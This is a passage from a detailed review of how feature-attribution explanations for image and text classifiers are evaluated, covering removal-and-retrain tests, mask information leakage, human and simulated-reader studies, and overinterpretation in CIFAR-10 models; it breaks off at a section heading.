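Retraining creates its own problem, which a strip of four cells can illustrate. One cell is red, with all four positions equally likely, and each of the others is black or white at random. The label is "left" or "right", depending on which half contains the red cell.

An accurate map ranks the red cell highest. The test replaces that cell with a grey one. The remaining cells are random, so their colours reveal nothing about the label, but a retrained classifier can use the grey cell to predict the label correctly every time. Accuracy doesn't drop, so the test gives the accurate map the worst possible score.

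The same weakness can give a misleading map a perfect score. Suppose the map highlights cell 4 when the label is "left" and cell 1 when the label is "right", but never the red cell. If the test keeps only the highlighted cell and greys out the other three, a retrained classifier can predict the label from the position of the remaining cell.

| Map | Fill | Accuracy with the top cell deleted (lower is better) | Accuracy with only the top cell kept (higher is better) |
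|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Grey | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading | Grey | 100% | 100% |
| Accurate | Random black or white | 50% | 100% |
| Misleading | Random black or white | 100% | 50% |

Neither test can distinguish the two maps when the cells are grey, but both rate the accurate map as better when the cells are randomly black or white, which makes the gaps invisible.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, split the outcome of such a test into three terms. Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the image after filling. Then

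$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is all the information about the label in the filled image, which limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. On the right, the feature information is what the filled image adds for a reader who already knows the mask, and the mask information is what the mask's outline reveals by itself. The last term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask adds for a reader who already has the filled image. If the gaps are obvious, the mask adds nothing to the filled image, so the mitigator is zero and the mask information counts in full.

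When the top cell of the accurate map is deleted, the grey fill gives 1 = 0 + 1 − 0 bits and the random fill gives 0 = 0 + 1 − 1 bits.

### How much real masks reveal

Rong and colleagues measured how much information about the class leaks through the masks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each in its plain form and in three versions that combine explanations of noisy copies of the image. For each method, they trained a network to predict the class from the masks alone, without pixel values. The highest accuracy was almost 80 per cent, from integrated gradients with SmoothGrad. A classifier given the full photographs reached about 85 per cent, and guessing would give 10 per cent.

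The mitigator could still have cancelled this. To check, the researchers trained another network to find the filled pixels in images where every gap was filled with the same colour. The network made almost no errors, so the mitigator was close to zero.

This experiment tested networks but not people. A mask can follow the outline of an object, so people might recognise a ship or a horse in some masks. Nobody knows how much of the 80 per cent they would miss.

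The leak makes a method look worse when the test deletes its top-ranked pixels and better when the test keeps them. Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, whose masks revealed the most, ranked last of four related methods in the deletion test and first in the test that kept those pixels.

Rong and colleagues hide the mask by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones has a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all of them together. They then add a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that exactly equal the average of their neighbours. The network that looked for filled pixels made many more errors on these images, though it could still find some.

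With this fill, the two kinds of test ranked the eight methods much more similarly. The rank correlation rose from −0.01 to 0.61, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad now came first of the four in both.

Retraining also changed the ordering less. When the test deleted the top pixels, the correlation between the results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. The researchers therefore dropped retraining from their final test, ROAD (remove and debias), which took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

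Agreement about the order of methods doesn't mean agreement about accuracy, as their results for integrated gradients with SmoothGrad show:

| Top pixels deleted | Constant fill, retrained | Constant fill, original classifier | Interpolated, retrained | Interpolated, original classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.9% | 44.1% | 69.7% | 67.7% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 14.7% | 67.5% | 45.6% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 10.9% | 60.4% | 24.6% |

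With a constant fill, the retrained classifier does as well with half the pixels removed as with a tenth removed, probably because it relies on the outline. Interpolation narrows the gap between the two classifiers, but the gap is still 22 points when half the pixels are removed, so the original classifier probably still loses some accuracy because the images are unfamiliar. The improvement in consistency on CIFAR-10 only partly extended to Food-101, a set of larger photographs. There, interpolation brought the two kinds of test closer together with retraining but moved them slightly further apart without retraining, and ROAD does not use retraining.

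The choice of fill is a compromise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares fill values and finds that those that keep an image close to normal also remove less information from it. Another way to keep an evaluator from learning the code is to train it on random masks, as with EVAL-X, though such an evaluator has the weakness with unusual masks described above.

### Blurring a map improves its score

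Compact gaps affect these scores even when the mask encodes nothing. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR with two kinds of random mask that did not depend on any model. One deletes scattered pixels and the other deletes a single rectangle of the same total area. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, a classifier retrained with half the pixels deleted reached 71 per cent accuracy with scattered gaps and 28 per cent with a rectangle. With 90 per cent deleted, accuracy was 62 and 5 per cent. Scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels that repeat much of the lost information, whereas a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

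If shape alone can do this, then smoothing a map should improve its score. That would be awkward for ROAR because, by the data-processing inequality, a blur that uses only the map can't add information about the model. Song and colleagues prove that the score can improve even as that information vanishes.

Their example has two features, each a fair coin toss, and the label equals the first. Depending on the model, the map ranks either feature highest, with equal probability. The test deletes the top-ranked feature and retrains a classifier. Half the time, the feature that determines the label remains, so the classifier can reach 75 per cent accuracy. A second map replaces both scores with their sum, then subtracts a tiny amount from the second feature's score. The original scores always have the same sum, so this map is the same for every model and always ranks the first feature highest.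 It contains no information about the model, yet accuracy falls to 50 per cent, which is the best possible score because lower accuracy is better on this test.

They then tried two simple operations on real maps, a slight Gaussian blur and max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. They compared results in 81 cases, covering three datasets, nine kinds of map (including controls) and three shares of deleted pixels. The table counts the cases in which average accuracy fell, since lower accuracy means a better score.

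| Test | Max-pooling | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These counts give the direction of the effect but not its size, and some of the differences were small. The effect was strongest on the bird photographs. Grad-CAM showed no clear pattern, probably because its maps are already coarse. Among the unprocessed maps, smoothness accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels deleted. This correlation is based on only a few methods, so other differences between them may contribute.

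*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, a 2021 paper that proposes an attribution method, had already reported the same thing on a small scale. Two methods with smoother maps scored slightly better on ROAR, but the difference largely disappeared after the proposed method's maps were smoothed.

ROAD doesn't solve this problem because it hides the mask only after the map has determined which pixels to delete. Song and colleagues treat the shape effect as separate from the mask leak. They don't recommend abandoning either test, but they advise against ranking methods by score alone and suggest also reporting how smooth the maps are. Their experiments cover only images, and results may differ for text or tables.

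The theorem doesn't prove that a blurred map is a worse explanation. Like stretching the brightness scale, blurring can make information already in the map easier to use, because it can average out noise. In some cases, this could explain a better score after blurring. But the random rectangle can't benefit in this way because it contains no information about the model.

### Subtracting the map from the image

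Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to deleting whole pixels at all. (Seo also co-wrote the blurring study.) Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One map scores the pixels 1, 2 and 0, which matches the difference exactly, and another scores them 2, 1 and 0. A classifier can separate the images as long as either of the first two pixels remains, so accuracy drops only when both are gone, and the two maps get the same test result.

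GOAR instead subtracts the attribution map from the image with gradually increasing strength. Like a mask, subtraction can leak the class to a retrained classifier, in this case through a faint pattern left in the image. To remove the pattern, GOAR adds a little noise and cleans the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into realistic ones. Without this step, every attribution method scored worse than a random map.

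The evidence for GOAR comes mainly from cases where the correct attributions are known. On Adult, a census dataset, its scores had a correlation of 0.97 with how well each attribution method found the features that an interpretable model used. The correlation was −0.75 for ROAR and −0.48 for EVAL-X, so both tended to give worse methods higher scores. GOAR also did best on nearly every other measure of agreement, but its developers made these comparisons themselves, and its diffusion model adds computation and can miss some patterns. The developers accept that deleting pixels is reasonable if the aim is only to rank individual pixels.

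### What recent papers use

Papers that propose new methods still rely heavily on removal-based tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has one of the more thorough evaluations. Its method moves from the baseline to the input by adding the image's broad structure before its fine detail, which gives less noisy maps. The paper reports insertion and deletion curves, ROAR with an average-value fill, and ROAD, which was included specifically because of the mask leak. It also checks whether the maps fall on the labelled object. The method had the best ROAD score on all three networks.

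They say the ROAD run used "a fixed imputer". If "fixed" means a constant fill, as it does in Rong and colleagues' paper, the run did not hide the mask. Information leaking through the mask can't explain their success on ROAR, because there it would have raised accuracy and worsened the score. The smoothness of their maps might explain it, but the main comparisons don't include blurred versions of the competing maps, which would help show whether the improvement came from a better path or from smoothness.

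Other recent papers use simpler fills. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) replaces pixels with a mean value. Its "leakage" ratio measures the effect of pixels outside the target object and is unrelated to the mask. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) adds pixels to an image of solid noise, where the outline of the added region can be visible. For text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes a test that removes 5 per cent of the words or word fragments at a time and counts how often the model's answer changes. These papers are too few to show how common controls for the leak are, but they do show that awareness of it hasn't led to a standard test.

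### What a good score supports

Hooker and colleagues want explanations to be both meaningful to people and accurate about the model, but they built ROAR to test only accuracy. A test of accuracy should sometimes reward signals that people can't see. If a classifier relies on a texture that nobody notices, an accurate map highlights that texture and should score well.

This is a good defence of hidden features in the image, but it doesn't extend to the outline of the gaps. The classifier being explained never used that outline, because the test created it. A peer review of the ROAR paper, published by NeurIPS (2019), raises the related difficulty that the goal of an importance score is unclear, and that the paper counts whatever a classifier can use as important information.

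How to interpret a score depends on whether the test deletes or keeps the top pixels. If the test replaces them with a constant fill and retrains, low accuracy means that the new classifier could not find the label in the remaining pixels or in the mask's outline. An outline that leaks the class can't cause low accuracy, but a compact mask can, so a random mask of similar shape is a useful control. High accuracy is ambiguous, because the map may be poor or the outline may reveal the class. If the test keeps the top pixels instead, high accuracy counts as a good score, but it may come from the leak.

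Even a clean ROAR result describes the retrained classifier and the dataset, and the original model may have worked differently. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital tag on the X-ray, and a faithful map highlights the tag. With the tag deleted, a retrained classifier can learn to use the lungs instead. Accuracy then stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Tests without retraining measure the original model, but on images unlike those it was trained on.

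No version of these tests measures what a person learns from a map. Hooker and colleagues note that people often prefer methods such as SmoothGrad because the maps look less noisy. ROAR ranked SmoothGrad below a random baseline, while ROAD, on a different dataset, ranked integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad among the best. Neither result shows whether seeing the map helps a person predict the model's output.

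## What happens when people and programs get the same explanations?

Removal-based tests measure what a classifier can do with the pixels that an explanation marks. To find out what people learn from an explanation, a researcher has to ask them questions, which a program can also answer. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used programs this way to help plan user studies, most of which compare only a few explanation methods because they are slow and expensive. Their method, SimEvals, trains a program on the information that participants would see, and its results suggest which explanations are worth showing to people.

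### A program takes the test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a question with a known answer, such as what a model will predict for a given person.
2. For many cases, collect everything a participant would see, such as the person's details and the explanation.
3. Train a program on some of these cases, together with the correct answers.
4. Test the program on new cases, then repeat the process with a different explanation or with none.

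This resembles the procedure for estimating usable information, except that it counts correct answers and the target is whatever the study asks about.

Chen and colleagues tried three questions. The first was whether a model would predict, from census data, that someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The human results for this question come from a 2020 user study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal.

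The second question was counterfactual. Participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and said whether a longer item would cost more. Each item came with its own pricing model, so nobody could answer by memorising one model's behaviour.

The third was whether the training data of an income model gave the average age of 38 in place of some high earners' real ages. Participants saw scatter plots of the scores for 1,000 people, while the program received the scores as numbers.

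For the furniture and data-fault questions, the researchers recruited 80 people each on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and assigned 20 to each type of explanation. Everyone answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions.

An Anchors explanation gives an if–then rule under which the model's prediction should stay the same. A GAM is a model that adds up one curve per feature, so each curve directly shows its feature's contribution.

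| Question | Explanation | Program, less data | Program, more data | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model predict? | LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 94.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | None | 82.3% | 85.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Would a longer item cost more? | LIME | 92.9% | 99.2% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 56.3% | 57.3% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 56.0% | 57.3% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
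| | None | 52.1% | 57.9% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Is the training data faulty? | SHAP | 84.0% | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 87.7% | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 56.9% | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | None (prediction only) | 57.4% | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

"Less" and "more" mean 16 and 100 training examples for the census question, and 4 and 100 for the furniture question. For the data-fault question, they mean scores from 10 and 1,000 people per question. The program did better than people in every row.

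### When neither reader can answer

With SHAP, both readers did badly on the furniture question, and a simple example shows why. Suppose length contributes −(length − 12.5)² to the price, so the price rises until the length reaches 12.5 and then falls. Lengths of 12 and 13 both contribute −0.25. SHAP subtracts the average contribution, which is about −8.33 if lengths are spread evenly from 7.5 to 17.5. Both items therefore get a score of about 8.08, even though extra length raises the price of the first and lowers the price of the second.

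LIME's linear function, by contrast, slopes upward near 12 and downward near 13, so the sign of the score gives the answer.

A SHAP score can thus show how far the length is from the turning point, but not on which side, which limits how accurate any reader can be. In Chen and colleagues' data, the turning point is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 15, and the lengths shown are between 11.25 and 13.75. Suppose a reader can infer from the score both the distance to the turning point and whether it is a peak or a trough. For three-quarters of items, on average, the turning point could lie at that distance on either side, so the reader has to guess. For the rest, one of the two positions falls outside the range from 10 to 15, so the reader can work out the answer. The best possible accuracy is therefore 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 100 = 62.5 per cent.

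After 1,000 examples, the program reached 64.9 per cent with SHAP, with a standard error of 3.1 points, and 60.3 per cent with no explanation. It had probably found nearly all the useful information in the SHAP scores. A better display or more practice would have helped people little, because the scores don't contain the answer for most items.

The difference between the participants' 41.4 per cent and the result of the group with no explanation was not statistically significant. It therefore does not establish that SHAP misled them, although 41.4 per cent is lower than guessing would give.

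### How much of the gap comes from the explanation?

The program also did better when neither reader had an explanation, so the raw gap mixes skill at the task with skill at using the explanation. The next table subtracts each reader's accuracy without an explanation to separate the two. It uses 16 training examples for the census and furniture questions and 1,000 people's scores for the data fault.

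| Question and explanation | Program's gain | People's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction, LIME | 11.9 points | 11.2 points |
| Furniture price, LIME | 38.9 points | 20.8 points |
| Data fault, SHAP | 32.7 points | 26.7 points |

On the census question, LIME helped people about as much as it helped the program. Nearly all of the 12-point gap between them was already there without it. Comparing gains is imperfect because a program close to 100 per cent has little room to improve. For the data fault, people's accuracy without an explanation was below 50 per cent, which inflates their gain. Measured from 50 per cent, their gain would be 17.4 points. Only the furniture question shows a large difference in gains that neither problem explains.

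The LIME display in Hase and Bansal's study also included the prediction of LIME's own linear function for each case. On the census question, the program's accuracy after 16 examples with the feature weights alone was 86.3 per cent, only 4 points better than with no explanation. Much of its success with the full display may therefore have come from copying LIME's prediction.

The program reached 100 per cent with the full display, so the printed prediction must have been a very good guide. Participants could have done almost as well by copying it, if they could see it. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a study of how people reason from attributions, mentions Hase and Bansal's suspicion that people could not remember all the examples. That suggests participants relied at least partly on memory, while the program received an explanation with every test question. The figures of 81.9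 and 94.2 per cent may therefore describe two different tasks.

### Practice, pay and instructions

Lack of practice does not seem to explain the participants' lower accuracy. On the furniture question, the program reached 94.5 per cent with 16 examples, about as many as the 15 practice questions people had. Practice also made little difference to people, whose accuracy with LIME was 66.6 per cent during practice and 69.4 per cent in the test.

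The result depends on the program, though. Chen and colleagues mainly used a neural network. When they replaced it with LightGBM, which builds decision trees, accuracy with LIME was 48 per cent after 16 examples and 99.6 per cent after 64. After 16 examples, people were well ahead of LightGBM but well behind the neural network.

The data-fault comparison is less fair because the program could train on up to 1,000 examples, each containing the scores for many people. Its accuracy also depended on the network's design, which processed each person's scores separately and added up the results. When the researchers joined the results end to end instead, accuracy with SHAP scores for 100 people fell from 99.8 to 57.9 per cent, and the program needed 4.5 times as much training data to recover. The program was always right when the fault affected 20 or 30 per cent of high earners, but at 10 per cent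 its accuracy averaged 82.3 per cent and varied widely between runs.

Motivation could account for some of the gap. Participants received $2.50 for a task that took 21 minutes on average, and the researchers kept everyone's answers, including any careless ones, which would pull the average towards 50 per cent. But everyone received the same pay, and only the LIME group did clearly better than guessing on the furniture question, so at least some of its members were using the scores.

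Accuracy varied much more within that group than in the others, with a standard deviation of 28 points compared with 13 to 16. Chen and colleagues think many participants, but not all, learned how to use LIME. For example, if 43 per cent of the group had learned the rule and scored 95 per cent while the rest guessed, the average would be about 69 per cent. If they are right, the information was not machine-visible, because some participants could use it.

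In the furniture task, participants saw two measurements with a printed score beside each and only had to notice whether the score for length was positive, so poor eyesight or a bad colour scale can't explain the result. But the data-fault question used a different format for people, and the plots they saw may have hidden something that was clear in the numbers.

The instructions also mattered. In a pilot, the researchers told participants that a positive score meant the measurement contributed to a high price. Several people thought this meant that if length had a positive score, a longer item would cost more. The researchers then shortened the definition so that participants would learn from feedback instead. The misreading happens to be the right rule for this task with LIME, but it works only about half the time with SHAP. The longer instructions might therefore have made the gap for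 LIME much smaller, even though people would have misunderstood the scores.

### When people do better than programs

Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave people and programs the same ten training examples. The human participants used five features to predict a model's classification of a wine, a patch of forest or a person's income. One group saw signed attributions, drawn as bars pointing towards one answer or the other. A second group saw only the scores that supported the model's prediction, with negative scores set to zero, and a third saw no explanation.

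In a first study, 20 students thought aloud while they did the task. Everyone who saw signed attributions ended up adding the bars, at least roughly. In the example with scores of 3, −4 and 2, the total is 1, which indicates the positive answer. This works because SHAP scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output.

With the negative scores removed, the same person would see 3, 0 and 2. These scores show which features supported the prediction but not what the prediction was. Some participants compared the most important features with cases they remembered, some tried to recall which way each feature pointed, and some looked for patterns in the scores while ignoring the features' values. A few gave up on the explanation. The researchers suggest that saliency methods that remove negative scores, such as Grad-CAM, may be harder to interpret for the same reason.

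The main study had 335 participants, after 165 others had failed a comprehension test. Each participant was paid £9 for about 35 minutes. While they could see an explanation, people predicted the model's answers significantly better from signed attributions than from the features alone, and slightly better than from attributions without negative scores.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network on the ten examples. On the income data, all three did worse than people when signed attributions were available. People already know how to add, but a program has to learn from ten examples that it should add. Without explanations, two of the three programs did better than people. The researchers had adjusted the programs to imitate people's answers, so such programs may be able to do better than these results show.

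CoAX itself is a set of small models of the participants' strategies. Most of them rely on memory. When a new case x arrives, each remembered case x′ gets the weight

$$S(x,x') = e^{-\alpha d(x,x') + A}, \qquad A = -\lambda \ln \Delta t$$

Here d is the difference between the two cases, α sets how much that difference matters, and Δt is the time since the remembered case appeared. With λ fixed at 0.5, a case four times as old has half the weight. The model discards cases whose A falls below a threshold, then gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the remaining weight. To represent people who add up signed scores, CoAX skips the memory step and converts the total directly into a probability.

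The researchers fitted these models to each participant's answers and chose the best match. When participants could see signed attributions, adding was the only deliberate strategy that matched. Without negative scores, 37 to 39 per cent of matches were to a version of adding in which people remember each feature's direction. Another 22 to 35 per cent were to a strategy in which people ignore the explanation. Guessing best described about 14 per cent of all participants.

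CoAX predicted individual answers better than the three programs as measured by average log loss. On another measure, which penalises models for having more adjustable parameters, the nearest-neighbour method and the neural network did better than CoAX for signed attributions, although the paper's table marks CoAX as the best. The evidence that people add up attributions therefore comes as much from what participants said as from how well CoAX fits their answers. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used CoAX to simulate people with more features or more practice, but they present those results as hypotheses for later studies.

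### What the ranking of methods shows

Even if practice, pay or instructions explain much of the gap in the SimEvals study, its ranking of explanation methods is still informative. On the furniture question, LIME clearly helped both people and programs, while SHAP and GAM helped neither. The order reversed on the data-fault question, where SHAP and GAM helped both, and LIME helped people little, if at all. Careless participants would shrink the differences between methods, but they wouldn't reverse the order from one question to the next. The rankings for people and programs probably matched because the explanations contained different information and both groups used some of it.

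This also means that no method is best for every question. LIME's local slope shows what would happen if one feature changed. For the data-fault question, readers had to notice an odd pattern in the contributions at a particular age, and SHAP preserved that pattern better.

Chen and colleagues advise researchers to rely only on large differences. With Anchors, for instance, people were 5 points more accurate on the census question than with no explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. A screening test like this is most useful for finding explanations that are unlikely to help anyone.

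Even there it can be wrong if the program misses information that the explanations contain. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues trained programs to detect whether a classifier of dog breeds had learned from randomly mislabelled photographs. Programs given the photographs and saliency maps were right only 50 to 65 per cent of the time, and changes to their design didn't help. With the classifier's predictions in place of the maps, they were right more than 95 per cent of the time. People in the user study that inspired the test also relied mostly on the predictions. The maps may have lacked the information, or these programs, which trained for only ten passes through the data, may have failed to find it. The researchers saw no obvious clue when they looked at the maps themselves.

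Encoding is the opposite risk. Because the SimEvals program trains on explanations, L2X's single-pixel explanations of handwritten digits would probably score very well despite meaning nothing to most people. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their program doesn't check faithfulness. They avoided explanations that would help the program but mislead people, so the agreement between the two rankings applies only to methods that weren't built to encode.

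### Taking the explanation away before the test

A person who adds up SHAP bars can predict the model's answer without knowing anything else about the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) rules this out by providing explanations only during training. In its framework, a student learns to imitate a teacher, which is the model being explained, and then has to predict the teacher's answers to new cases without explanations. An explanation counts as useful if what the student learned from it helps with those predictions.

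In the main experiment, the teacher was a version of the language model BERT that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each explanation highlighted the 10 per cent of words with the highest scores. The students were other networks, and training rewarded them for giving more attention to the highlighted words. Attention is a set of weights that determines how much each word contributes when a network combines the words.

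The next table shows how often two of the students agreed with the teacher after training on 1,000 reviews. One was another BERT, and the other was an LSTM, an older type of language network. The attention row uses the teacher's attention weights as scores.

| Highlights during training | BERT student | LSTM student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 78.2% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 78.2% |
| Label code | 82.8% | 68.0% |
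| LIME | 91.3% | 79.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 80.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 81.1% |

The label code highlighted the first tenth of a review if the teacher's answer was positive and the second tenth if it was negative. A program that could see these highlights during the test would be right every time. Students that trained with the highlights but were tested without them did much worse than students that trained without any, because they had learned to pay attention to the wrong words.

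This protection is incomplete. In a second training method, Pruthi and colleagues had the student learn to predict the highlights alongside the teacher's answer. With this method and 4,000 reviews, a simpler LSTM agreed with the teacher 71.1 per cent of the time without highlights, 75.8 per cent with random ones, 77.1 per cent with LIME's and 77.4 per cent with the label code. Much of that student's improvement must have come from having an extra task during training, since random highlights carry no information about the teacher. Across all combinations of students and training methods, the rankings of explanation methods agreed moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.52.

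The researchers then gave the student's task to 30 crowdworkers. Each saw 40 reviews with highlights and the teacher's answers, then tried to predict the teacher's answers to 20 more reviews without highlights. Average accuracy was 68 per cent for those who had trained with LIME, 69 per cent with attention and 75 per cent with random words. None of the differences was statistically significant.

With only ten people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It also had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether highlights helped or hurt. The accuracy figures aren't comparable with the trained students' because the researchers chose the reviews so that the teacher was wrong about half of them, which means someone who judged every review correctly would have matched the teacher only about half the time.

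The larger CoAX study also tested people without explanations. Participants who had trained with explanations did significantly better than those who had never seen any. One plausible reason these results were more encouraging is that participants had to remember five features in a table rather than the whole vocabulary of film reviews. In Chen and colleagues' pilots, people already struggled with the furniture question when items had three or more features.

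### Comparing people with an ideal reader

A trained program is only one possible reader, and its accuracy depends on its design. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, compare people with an ideal reader instead. This reader knows how often every combination of evidence and outcome occurs, and always chooses the action with the best expected result. Let u(a, s) be the payoff for action a when the truth is s. The ideal reader's average payoff with the features X, and with no evidence at all, is

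$$R_X = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid X=x]\right], \qquad R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

The most that anyone could gain from the evidence is the difference between an ideal reader's average score with it and without it. If half of a set of hotel reviews are fake and each correct judgement earns one point, a reader with no evidence averages 0.5. If an ideal reader can always identify the fakes from the text, that reader's average score, R_X, is 1 and the potential gain is 0.5.

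Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reader who already has the features gains nothing from an explanation, because a fixed procedure computes the explanation from the features and the prediction. This result is the decision-making counterpart of the data-processing inequality, and neither applies if the explanation uses the true label. People can still benefit if the explanation makes the information in the features easier to use.

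The method therefore makes three comparisons. The first, the potential gain, shows whether the task leaves room for any help. The second estimates how much of that potential people already achieve without an explanation. The third measures how much their results improve when they get one.

They applied this to a 2019 study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without explanations, people's answers captured only about a fifth of the potential gain. The table shows how much each type of explanation raised accuracy.

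| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap from LIME | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Random heatmap | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Based on Guo and colleagues' figures, the potential gain was roughly 50 points. People had already achieved a fifth of that, which left about 40. An ideal reader who combined LIME heatmaps or similar reviews with people's own answers would have gained between a quarter and two-fifths of the remainder, or about 10 to 16 points. Participants gained 8 to 10, which seems close.

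The random heatmap makes this hard to interpret. Its highlights contain no information about the review, so an ideal reader would gain nothing from them, but people gained 7 points. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or rely more on the model. The same effect could explain most of the 10-point gain with real heatmaps. If the study had compared real heatmaps only with no heatmap, all 10 points would have seemed to come from the explanation.

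Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and 1 points. Most of the explanations contained almost no information that wasn't already reflected in people's own answers, so researchers could have predicted the result from a small trial without explanations.

The ideal reader's performance is harder to calculate for text than the formulas suggest, because every review is different and a reader that memorised them all would look perfect. To avoid this, the researchers group similar reviews and estimate how often each outcome occurs in each group. Grouping discards detail that participants can see, so the result is no longer a strict upper limit. Guo and colleagues recommend showing participants the same simplified information, but that isn't possible when reanalysing an old study.

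### Language models as stand-in readers

In another of their tests, Guo and colleagues used a language model in place of people. The task was to determine whether a classifier's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations listed the classifier's most important internal features, identified by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into simpler parts. The comparison between readers works the same way even though these are not input features.

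The ideal reader's accuracy rose as the explanation grew from one feature to three, then levelled off. The language model, Qwen3-14B, gained nothing from one or two features, 2 points from three and 4 points from five. With five features, the explanation alone contained nearly all the information the ideal reader needed, so the language model left most of that information unused.

The paper describes these answers as simulated human decisions, but no people took the test, so there is no evidence that people would have done as badly. Qwen3-14B is also a small model, and it answered from a prompt, while the SimEvals program was trained on the task. Qwen3-14B's failure shows little about whether the explanations contained the information, and a trained program is a better test of that. To find out whether a language model can stand in for people, researchers would need to compare its answers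 with people's answers on the same explanations, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did for CoAX.

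## Can an explanation mark the right features and still tell a person nothing?

In the furniture task, people could use LIME once they noticed whether a single score was positive, because everyone knows what length is. But a classifier may rely on patterns that people don't recognise. An accurate explanation has to mark those patterns, and a person may learn nothing from it.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, say that a classifier overinterprets when it treats parts of an image that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a class. They looked for overinterpretation in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs.

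### Fifty pixels out of 1,024

Their tool is the sufficient input subset. This is a small set of pixels that keeps the model's confidence in its answer above a threshold, such as 99 per cent, when every other pixel has the dataset's average colour. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 32 by 32 pixels, the search has four steps:

1. Mask each pixel in turn and record the model's confidence in the class it predicted for the full photograph.
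2. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal lowers that confidence least.
3. Repeat with the remaining pixels until none are left.
4. Put the pixels back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

This takes about half a million runs of the model per photograph. An ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would need about four billion, so the researchers instead ranked its pixels by gradient and removed 100 at a time.

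The search checks each subset of pixels on the model itself, so the pixels it finds are certainly enough for the model's answer. They may not be the ones that mattered most in the full photograph, because one photograph can contain several separate subsets that are each sufficient.

For three common networks, the average subset at 99 per cent confidence contained 2.2 to 2.5 per cent of the photograph, or 22 to 26 pixels. Carter and colleagues then kept the last 5 per cent of pixels remaining in the search, about 51 per photograph, and masked the rest. They also trained new networks on these masked photographs. The table shows accuracy on photographs outside the training set.

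| Network and input | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, full photographs | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Original network, selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Original network, random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| New network, trained and tested on selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| New network, trained and tested on random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The original networks did about as well with 51 selected pixels as with all 1,024, and were slightly more confident. Four volunteers who looked at 100 of these masked photographs named the right class 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They were right 40.0 per cent of the time when shown 30 per cent of the pixels, and 68.2 per cent of the time when shown half. On full CIFAR-10 photographs, people are right about 94 per cent of the time, according to an earlier estimate.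 The researchers think the volunteers did better than guessing because of colour, since a few blue pixels suggest an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

The volunteers had no practice with masked photographs and might have improved with some. The original networks had none either, but the search had selected pixels for their effect on those networks.

### Are these patterns in the data?

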